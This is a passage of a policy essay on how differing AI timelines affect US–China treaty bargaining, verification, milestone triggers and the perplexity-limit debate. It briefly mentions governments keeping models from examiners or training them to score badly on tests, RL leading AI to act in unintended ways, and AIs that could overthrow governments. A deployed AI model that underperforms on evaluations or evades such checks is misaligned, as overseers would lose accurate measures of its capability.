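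His model has two phases. First the states choose between two possible deals, one better for each side, and each waits for the other to give way. Then they carry out the chosen deal, and each can profit for a while by cheating before the other notices. Suppose that the deals give A a share of x or y, that going without a deal costs the states cA and cB a year, and that both discount the future at a rate r. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

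(x − y) / (r × [1 + cA + cB − (x − y)]).

A lower r means the states care more about the future, and they wait longer because whoever wins the better deal will benefit from it for longer.

In the second phase, a deal holds only if the states can detect cheating quickly enough. If cheating pays a a year, honest cooperation pays z, and discovery ends cooperation for good at a cost of c a year, the longest delay in detection that the deal can survive is

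ln[(a + c)/(a − z)] / r.

AI timelines affect the discount rate, r. If a government thinks decisive AI has a 20 per cent chance each year of making a deal irrelevant, it should add roughly 20 percentage points to the annual rate at which it discounts the deal's later benefits. Suppose the usual rate is 5 per cent, one deal gives A 0.7 and the other 0.3, each side loses 0.1 a year without a deal, and cheating yields 1.2.

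| Yearly chance of decisive AI, accepted by both | Average wait for a deal | Longest tolerable delay in detecting cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | about 7 years | just over 5 years |
| 20 per cent | 2 years | about 1½ years |

Governments that share a short timeline settle sooner but need much faster inspection. Governments that share a long one can tolerate slow inspection but may spend years arguing over terms. Neither shared belief removes both problems. The delay is less certain than the need for inspection, because Fearon allows the states only two possible deals and acknowledges that they might settle sooner if they could offer compromises.

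The model also implies that studies of serious negotiations will understate how often the fear of cheating prevents agreements. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so they stay away, discuss how inspection might work, or sign something vague. Serious talks therefore tend to occur where cheating is manageable. This could explain why fear of cheating seemed to play little part in the talks examined by several studies Fearon cites, including one of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn.

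### Identical beliefs in a race

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is the clearest example of a race between two countries that agree about everything, including that AGI will certainly arrive and that exactly one of them will develop it first. Both still accelerate if the gain from doing so exceeds the shared harm, so countries can race without disagreeing about timing.

Even when the harm exceeds the gain, agreement on the facts isn't enough. In the earlier case, with a gain of 16 units and a shared harm of 20, restraint also depends on trust. If one country accelerates, both suffer the harm anyway, so the other does better to accelerate too. Each should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure (the gain divided by the harm) that the other will. If both agree about the harm but are only 70 per cent sure of each other's restraint, they race.

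Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the danger and a reliable way to check each other's behaviour. They leave the effect of differing perceptions to later work.

### Hidden progress

Governments that agree about when decisive AI will arrive may still not know how close each other's laboratories are to it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that making this information public can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

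In their model, states race to build a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Each state decides how much effort to put into safety, and that effort slows its progress. The model has three information settings. In the unknown setting, a state does not know even its own capability. In the private setting, it knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the public setting, each state knows both capabilities.

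Publicity makes the race safer if the states discover that they are far apart, because the leader has room to be careful and the follower has little reason to gamble. If they discover that they are close, it makes the race more dangerous, because each neglects safety to get ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, gives the formulas. In the extreme case where the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing its lead. Suppose that each state values a safe victory by its rival a tenth as much as its own, and that capability and safety are on the same scale, where a safety level of 1 rules out disaster. With a capability gap of 0.1, the winner's technology causes a disaster 89 per cent of the time. This falls to 50 per cent with a gap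 of 0.45, and to zero with a gap of 0.9 or more.

Whether publicity helps on average depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In one simulation in the draft, the public setting was more dangerous than the private one only when a lead of 0.1 in performance gave a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of victory. In less decisive races, publicity was safer because states that learned they were far apart stopped cutting corners. The unknown setting was never more dangerous than the other two, since a state that cannot judge its own position has less reason to take risks.

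These findings are a problem for the idea that opening up AI laboratories would make a treaty easier to reach. Making progress public is most dangerous when the rivals are close and both believe that a narrow lead will decide the balance of power. A state that is far ahead could reduce the danger by showing its lead, but it may not want to reveal how it gained that lead.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more optimistic about openness. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states could misjudge each other. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage in effect replies that speed is itself dangerous, because competition already leads developers to neglect safety. The model supports Kreps on transparency only if the race is not too decisive or the rivals are far enough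 apart.

Voluntary openness would not be enough for a treaty, because each side would have to check what the other was hiding. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities that inspectors can observe, but military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often do the same things, so inspectors who could verify a limit on one would also see military and commercial secrets. Even if states agreed on a timeline, a state that allowed such inspections might lose its lead, and one that refused them could not prove that it was complying.

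They propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies would join to gain access to government contracts and other valuable markets. This might make some limits on military systems enforceable. It would help less with a treaty against decisive AI, because a company could develop such AI as a civilian product.

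### Why timing still matters

The weakness of this view is its assumption that both governments know how much power will shift, when no one has observed what decisive AI would do. In Powell's theory, the shift that matters is the one B expects, and its size depends partly on B's timeline. In the two-period example, if B puts the probability of decisive AI next year at 90 per cent, it expects A's chance of winning to rise by 36 percentage points. If B puts the probability at 10 per cent, it expects a rise of only 4 points. The commitment problem is severe in the first case and absent in the second, even though the laboratories and the lack of a world court are the same in both.

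Research on the spread of nuclear weapons suggests the same. Emery and colleagues note that in a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, a strong state's estimate of when its rival would finish a weapons programme predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. The newsletter Import AI similarly answered "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" when it discussed whether the AI race would make war more likely.

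This reply makes timelines important again, but not the gap between them. A's promise is worthless because B believes decisive AI is near, whether or not A agrees. If the governments come to agree on the late forecast, the danger of an attack falls, but if they agree on the early one, the result depends on whether inspectors can verify a halt. In the first row of the table, where both put the chance at 90 per cent, a verifiable halt would keep the odds even and give each side 5, which is better than the 4 that each expects from a conflict. A would accept the halt because B would otherwise attack. In the second row, A would refuse it because A expects more than 6 if a sceptical B leaves it alone. Persuading B that decisive AI is close could therefore lead to either the treaty or the attack, so a government that wants the treaty would do well to work out the inspections before it makes the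 argument.

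## The view that states can trade on their different timelines

A treaty can bind both states from the day they sign it, or some of its duties can begin only after a milestone trigger, which is an observable event such as an AI system passing an agreed test. Such a duty seems like a small burden to a government that thinks the event is decades away, so two governments with different timelines have something to trade.

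### A duty that begins with a milestone

Suppose state A wants state B to open its largest data centres to foreign inspectors. B would lose 10 units of value through lost secrets and delays, and A would gain 8. A will offer at most 8 in return and B will accept no less than 10, so they cannot agree on inspections that start now.

But they might agree that inspections will start only if, within five years, an AI system can do the work of a whole research team. A puts the chance of this at 60 per cent and B at 10 per cent. A therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from the promise, while B expects to lose 0.1 × 10 = 1. If A compensates B with anything between 1 and 4.8, both expect to gain. For example, if A gives B 3 when they sign, A expects to come out 1.8 ahead and B 2 ahead. The compensation could be a concession on something else, such as export controls.

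All of this gain comes from the disagreement. If both put the chance at 60 per cent, A would expect to gain 4.8 from the promise and B would expect to lose 6. With these values, a deal is possible only if A thinks the trigger is more than 1.25 times as likely as B does.

An open bet would suit them even better. A could pay nothing up front and 4 after five years if the milestone has not arrived. A sees a 40 per cent chance of having to pay, so it expects the bet to cost 1.6. B is 90 per cent sure of being paid, so it expects to receive 3.6. By their own estimates, A comes out 3.2 ahead and B 2.6, because each has agreed to pay in the case it thinks less likely.

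Negotiation researchers call such a deal a contingent contract. If the seller of a company expects its sales to double and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a low price now and a further payment if sales do double. David Lax and James Sebenius argued in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) that negotiators often create value from their differences, including their different expectations. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie added in *Betting on the Future* (1999) that a contingent contract can expose a bluff, since someone who refuses to bet on their own confident forecast may not believe it.

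Governments could learn something about each other's beliefs from the payment each demands for accepting a conditional duty. In Fearon's model, a state learns nothing from announcements that its rival loses nothing by making. But if B says that decisive AI is decades away and still demands a fortune for a duty that would begin only when such AI is near, A may doubt that B believes what it says. The demand would be weak evidence, though, because B might fear that A would manipulate the trigger.

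Bazerman and Gillespie also warned that such contracts need continuing contact between the parties, enforceable terms, and an outcome that both sides can observe. Companies with a good accountant and access to a court usually have all three, but rival states often have none.

### What happens when the milestone arrives

Suppose that A pays 3 on signing and the milestone arrives two years later. Inspections would now cost B the full 10, and B keeps the 3 whether or not it lets the inspectors in. A could offer more money, but the inspections are worth only 8 to A, less than the 10 B would need. B is therefore better off leaving the agreement, which is the commitment problem again.

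Holding back the payment doesn't solve this. If A paid only after the inspections, it would pay at most 8, and B would still want 10. A has to pay either at the start or if the milestone never arrives, and neither option gives A leverage over B when the duty begins.

B will stay only if leaving brings some other penalty of at least 10. B should be fairly willing to accept such a penalty when it signs, since it sees only a 10 per cent chance that the question of leaving will arise. But a suitable penalty is hard to find. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with states outside the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals under which the parties would hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's development by withholding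 a key. Without such hardware, Finke expects damage to a state's reputation to be the main penalty for a violation.

A and B could still reach a deal despite considerable mistrust. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will honour the duty, the promise is still worth 2.4 to A, and B would accept as little as 1 for it. But a government that never intends to comply would also accept little for its promise, so B's willingness to do so may be a sign of bad faith as well as of scepticism.

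A conditional deal is more likely to last when its terms follow what each side could get without it. In the two-timeline model, A would accept no less than 0.65 of the prize and B would concede no more than 0.625, so no fixed treaty suited both. Suppose that the halt instead gives A 0.55 if no milestone arrives during the term, and 0.8 if one arrives that both accept as proof that decisive AI is within reach. A thinks such a milestone is 60 per cent likely, so it values the deal at 0.70. B thinks it is 10 per cent likely, so it expects to concede only 0.575. Each expects to do 0.05 better than by racing. This gain exactly equals the loss that racing itself would cause it, as it would if the two agreed about the date.

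Nor does either state have a reason to leave the treaty when the milestone arrives. Both then expect that a race would give A 0.75 and B 0.15 after costs, while the treaty gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

This treaty has two practical problems. First, a halt that works may also stop the research that would have produced the milestone, and then A would never get the larger share, even if it was right about the date. The milestone would have to be reachable under the halt, perhaps through research that the treaty permits. Second, B would have to hand over a quarter of everything in dispute because of a test result, which its leaders would probably struggle to justify at home.

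### What an offer to bet gives away

A should also ask why B is willing to bet. Suppose A suspects that B has run a secret experiment to test whether the milestone is near. A bad result would mean a 10 per cent chance that the milestone arrives within five years, and a good result would mean a 90 per cent chance. A thinks the two results are equally likely, so it initially puts the chance at 50 per cent. B then offers to accept the inspection duty in return for 3.

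B would make this offer only after a bad result, because a good one would raise its expected cost to 9. Once A realises this, it lowers its estimate to 10 per cent, which makes the promise worth only 0.8 to A, less than the 1 that B needs. At a price of 9 or more, B would accept the duty whatever the experiment had shown, but A would then value the promise at only 4, so no price is acceptable to both states.

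The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind, the no-trade theorem, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If traders have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and would interpret any given piece of evidence in the same way, then new private information gives them no reason to trade. Each would learn from the others' willingness to trade that the deal was bad.

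States can therefore bet on a public disagreement much more easily than on one that rests on secret information. If B's officials and scientists have argued publicly for years that decisive AI is remote, A can attribute B's willingness to ask for little in return to those opinions. If B has unreleased models and has only recently become sceptical, A should be suspicious. A trigger that any laboratory in the world could set off would help a little, because B's knowledge of its own laboratories would matter less.

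The theorem also applies only when the parties have nothing to gain except from the bet itself. Two states that want to avoid a race have something else to gain, so suspicion may worsen the terms of a deal without preventing it.

### Choosing the trigger

Both governments have to accept the measure, and neither should be able to distort or hide the result. The trigger must also fire early enough for them to act. For a bet to work, the two sides must also disagree about how likely the trigger is to fire. B may put the chance of decisive AI at 10 per cent and yet be 90 per cent sure that some model will soon reach a given test score. B would then expect to lose 9 from a duty tied to that score, which is more than A could offer even if it were certain of the outcome. Regulators like smooth, predictable measures, but two governments will probably agree on where such measures are heading, which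 leaves them little to bet on.

The amount of computation used in training was once the natural candidate for a trigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers had been improving models mainly by scaling up, which took large quantities of scarce chips and energy. Regulators could track these inputs and use them to predict roughly how capable a model would be. That link has since weakened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and in many cases far fewer, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A trigger at 10^26 operations would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

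Test scores are closer to what matters, but a test becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The best model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93 per cent, and a trigger that negotiators had set at 95 per cent would still not have been met.

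An index that combines many tests stays useful longer than a single test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses one to show that the best models began to improve about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. But a government that wants to avoid a duty can keep its best model away from the examiners, or train it to score badly.

The automation of AI research is probably the best sign that decisive AI is near, because systems that improve AI could speed up all later development. But it is also part of the disagreement, since a sceptic will doubt that it is coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a laboratory divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. A government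 would be much more reluctant to give its rival's inspectors the same access, and without it each side would have only the figures the other chose to report.

Accidents and attacks are easier for outsiders to see. Finke finds their absence weak evidence for loosening limits, since AI can be safe under restrictions and dangerous without them. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause an incident deliberately. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. A trigger set off by any incident would therefore have fired about once a day, while one that required a catastrophe might fire too late.

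### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 the leading American laboratories began to argue in public about which measure to use. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). AI developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

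Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned this into a broader proposal eight days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman offered a measure that could serve as a trigger, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

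Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity.

One problem is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts to solve problems or write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a composite measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

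The same problem looks worse in OpenAI's own data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining. Two governments relying on a perplexity trigger would have seen very little change in those years.

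Kaplan also argued that a laboratory could easily worsen its score without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, and it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons to change how its models divide text into units, which also changes the score.

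Kaplan's remaining objection was that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways that people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same reply that laboratories could use the time under a cap to find better training methods.

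Such unused methods would be a serious problem for a treaty. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the limit could catch up quickly by applying everything it had learned in the meantime, and that others might steal the methods. The longer a halt lasted, the more a state might gain by leaving it. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would prefer one that also restricted the research.

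A perplexity trigger might also leave very little time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If negotiators set a limit 0.05 below the current level, OpenAI would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but about four months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

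Everyone in this exchange was writing about laboratories, not states. According to Constantin, Altman did tell the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so one government could write rules for both and punish a breach, while no one could do that for the United States and China. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security.

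The two companies also broadly agree, in that Pachocki and Kaplan both favour limits and treat rapid progress as a present concern, but they disagree about which measure to use. Governments with different timelines would probably find it harder to choose one. Each would suspect the other of picking a measure to get a particular result. OpenAI's scores also come from a test set drawn from its own code, which a Chinese laboratory could hardly use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for companies. States would find this harder because they would need a third party that both trusted to keep the test set secret.

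### Conditions for ending a limit

A limit that takes effect immediately can still be set to end at a milestone. In a paper written for a July 2026 workshop, Finke considers which conditions should allow the parties to loosen or end a cap on training compute. Finke rates possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the remaining danger, how easily the parties can verify them, and how much freedom they leave each state.

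| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The condition that measures the danger most accurately is only moderately verifiable, and the easiest ones to verify are less accurate. Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening it. If the parties could not accept them, they could agree to extend the cap for two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which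 a frontier data centre has been built so far.

Postponement avoids an argument that the parties might lose today, but it does not let them trade on their different timelines. Finke assumes the parties have similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted AI and take its dangers about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, but makes no assumption about whether they agree on timing. On these assumptions, Finke ranks accuracy above freedom to leave, and freedom to leave above verifiability.

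Governments with different timelines might not share that ranking. By Finke's reasoning, a state that worries less about large-scale danger should care more about its sovereignty, so a sceptical government would want an easy exit, while a worried one would want a condition that depended on the actual danger. They might also disagree about the five years. The government that gives decisive AI a 20 per cent chance each year thinks that, without the cap, such AI would probably have arrived by the time the organisation chose the conditions. The other would wonder why it should extend a restriction after five uneventful years.

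### Treaties with conditional duties

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that named criteria for ending the whole agreement. Some other treaties contain conditional duties, but their record is not encouraging for promises about future technology.

Sebenius had worked for the American delegation on the talks for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which included payment rules for mining the deep seabed, an industry that did not yet exist. Governments disagreed about how profitable it would be. Under one option, a mining company would pay a share of its net proceeds that rose with its rate of return, from 35 to 70 per cent. Governments that expected large profits could therefore expect large payments, while those that expected small profits had less to fear. But the United States refused to sign the convention, for reasons that went well beyond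 the payments, and a new agreement in 1994 set the detailed schedule aside before commercial mining had begun, so no payments ever came due under it.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a successor, the Second London Naval Treaty. It limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, or 16 inches if any party to the old treaty had not accepted the smaller figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. The new treaty also let the three governments exceed its limit of 35,000 tons if an outsider did. Early in 1938 they asked Japan what it was building. Japan refused to tell them, and that June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was secretly building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

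These triggers worked in the sense that the parties acted on them when they fired. The parties didn't need to know the *Yamato*'s true size, because they treated Japan's silence as reason enough to act, and negotiators could write the same rule into an AI agreement by counting a refused inspection as the milestone. But the clauses released governments from a limit when a rival would not accept it, so governments could comply without giving up anything they wanted to keep. A sceptical state would have to give up much more if a milestone obliged it to stop its own laboratories just as it discovered that decisive AI was close after all.

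## The view that no decisive threshold exists

A government that thinks decisive AI is thirty years away still accepts that AI could one day let one state dominate the rest. Another government might expect AGI next year but deny that AGI, or anything that followed it, would give any state that dominance, so its officials would have no date for decisive AI.

### A dispute over the size of the prize

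In the two-timeline model, state A gets 0.55 of the prize if decisive AI does not arrive and 0.8 if it does, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If the two governments agree about when AGI will arrive but only A thinks it would be decisive, B expects a race to leave A with 0.55 whatever A's laboratories build, so B will never concede more than 0.60.

| Chance of AGI within the term, accepted by both | Least A will accept | Most B will concede if it thinks AGI decisive | Most B will concede if it does not |
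|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If both governments think AGI would be decisive and share a forecast, the range stays at 0.10 however soon they expect it. If B does not think AGI would be decisive, the range shrinks as AGI gets closer and disappears once both put the chance of AGI above 40 per cent. Convincing B that AGI is near would not make it concede more, because B does not think AGI would be decisive at any date.

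The result reverses if the leading state is the doubter. A would then accept as little as 0.50, while a frightened B that put the chance of AGI at 60 per cent would concede up to 0.75. If neither government believes in the threshold, the range returns to 0.10, but only if they still lose something by racing. Both may instead see the race as ordinary industrial growth and have no wish to stop it.

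During talks on a five-year treaty, a government that says "never" is hard to distinguish from one that says "not for decades". With these numbers, B concedes up to 0.60 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. The two governments differ in what would change their minds. One with a late timeline should revise it when AI improves faster than it expected, but one that rejects the threshold may have expected that improvement all along. A milestone trigger doesn't solve this problem, because B can agree that an AI will soon pass the test and still deny that passing it matters.

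### The case for a threshold

The usual name for this idea, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but describe how supporters of racing expect AGI to produce such a lead. AGI could do most or all human work, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up science and industry. The state that controlled them would turn its wealth and technology into military superiority. If the systems also improved AI itself, each advance could bring the next one sooner, and a small lead could become a very large one before anyone responded.

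AI could be decisive without meeting Bostrom's standard, which is the ability to dominate the world. A state could gain a large and lasting advantage that falls short of this, so a government might think world domination is unrealistic and still fear coming second.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on a decisive threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and that rivals who expected this would sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It depends on what each side believes, because a government that saw nothing decisive in its rival's project would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre, and its threats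 to do so would not be very credible.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the US Senate a more concrete case, drawn from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could match a million human programmers from the top 1 per cent. The first of his five problems is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and gives its owner a large first-mover advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't launch one in return. He presented this as a possibility the government should plan for. His second problem fits poorly with the first, because he says that states have historically gained more military advantage from adopting a technology well than from getting it first.

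By late 2026, some observers thought the threshold might be close. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon be able to build an AI that could develop its own successor. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that AIs able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any fixed level of capability would be decisive. If AI advances in many small steps, a state at step 30 might overwhelm one at step 15 but not one at step 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, and large leads are hard to keep. A follower can train its models on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means protection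 against the most capable states. Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, asks what the winner could do with a lead of perhaps six months that would permanently change its position.

If the lead is what counts, a treaty could try to keep the two sides close together instead of stopping AI, for instance by giving each access to the other's models. The follower, at least, would find that more attractive than a halt. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, however, rivals who know they are close neglect safety to get ahead.

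### Nuclear retaliation after AGI

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the most developed argument that the military threshold does not exist, at least between nuclear powers. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so pointing to a more powerful system is not enough to rebut his argument.

His starting point is that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has far more warheads, soldiers and money, but this has not made North Korea give up its weapons. Before 1945 a richer country could expect to turn its wealth into conquest, but even if AGI made a country much richer today, it still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

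Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue. AGI might make a state stronger, but it would not make that state care more about Taiwan, for example, than its opponent does.

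To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would have little basis for trusting those figures because it could not rehearse the operation. The defender could also add decoys.

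The arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent. The best reply from people who believe in a threshold is that an AI that broke into the enemy's command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from outside networks and could be stricter about it. He also expects damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered.

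A perfect defence looks even harder. Missiles can change course at random, and a state that could not get its missiles through could smuggle bombs into enemy cities or hide them near enemy ports. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal.

These examples reflect general limits on what any intelligence could do, including the laws of physics, randomisation and complexity. An AI has no basis for predicting which route a general will take if he chooses it by tossing a coin in private. Fearon doubts that AGI could forecast whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because it would lack the necessary information, much as it would for next week's lottery numbers. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm cannot be used until people have built the factories,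 trained the crews and settled many disputes about how to use it.

Fearon admits he has no answer to some imaginable powers, such as an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if people can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no sensible policy is possible. Even then, a race would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such a machine.

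Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident that deterrence would hold. They suggest that fast autonomous weapons could disable command systems, and that better intelligence could reveal the location of submarines and launchers. Even the impression that a rival could do this might put nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Fearon partly agrees, since he thinks AGI could for a time make a first strike more likely to succeed, and that restoring deterrence could be costly and dangerous. He also allows that AGI might help a state seize marginal territory or give China an early advantage in an attack on Taiwan. His argument that nuclear powers are safe from conquest applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons, against which a rival's AGI could be decisive.

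Fearon's argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, so two governments that accepted it could disagree about the date by decades and have little reason to let that disagreement affect their bargaining over territory or survival. He does find it plausible that a shorter timeline would be more destabilising, because governments might panic and malicious uses might spread before anyone controlled them.

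### The slow path from invention to power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses economic history to argue that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, through their whole economies than by inventing it first or dominating the new industry around it. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which put computers to use more widely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied the military effects of earlier general-purpose technologies, think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance.

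If Ding is right, AI may still change the balance of power, but over decades. There would then be no decisive threshold, and much of Powell's commitment problem would disappear too, because the rising state would have time to compensate its rival. Slow diffusion would also mean that a treaty capping training restricted the wrong thing. A government that measured power by the use of AI in factories, as China might given its emphasis on applications, would care more about access to chips and markets than about who had the best model.

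Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the broader case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that many steps come between a better model and that point. Companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Many of the limits lie outside the AI, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

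One of their examples is weaker evidence for their view than it seems. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. Some barriers to adoption are evidently just poor product design, which a company can fix very quickly.

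The diffusion argument may also not apply as well to armies as to economies. A general can order soldiers to use AI, whereas a hospital must persuade its doctors. A cyberweapon needs even less adoption, because it acts on computers the victim has already installed. The diffusion argument is therefore weaker against Mitre's wonder weapon than against an AI-run factory, and Fearon's points about disconnected systems and surviving weapons are a better answer to the wonder weapon.

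### After a year of rapid progress

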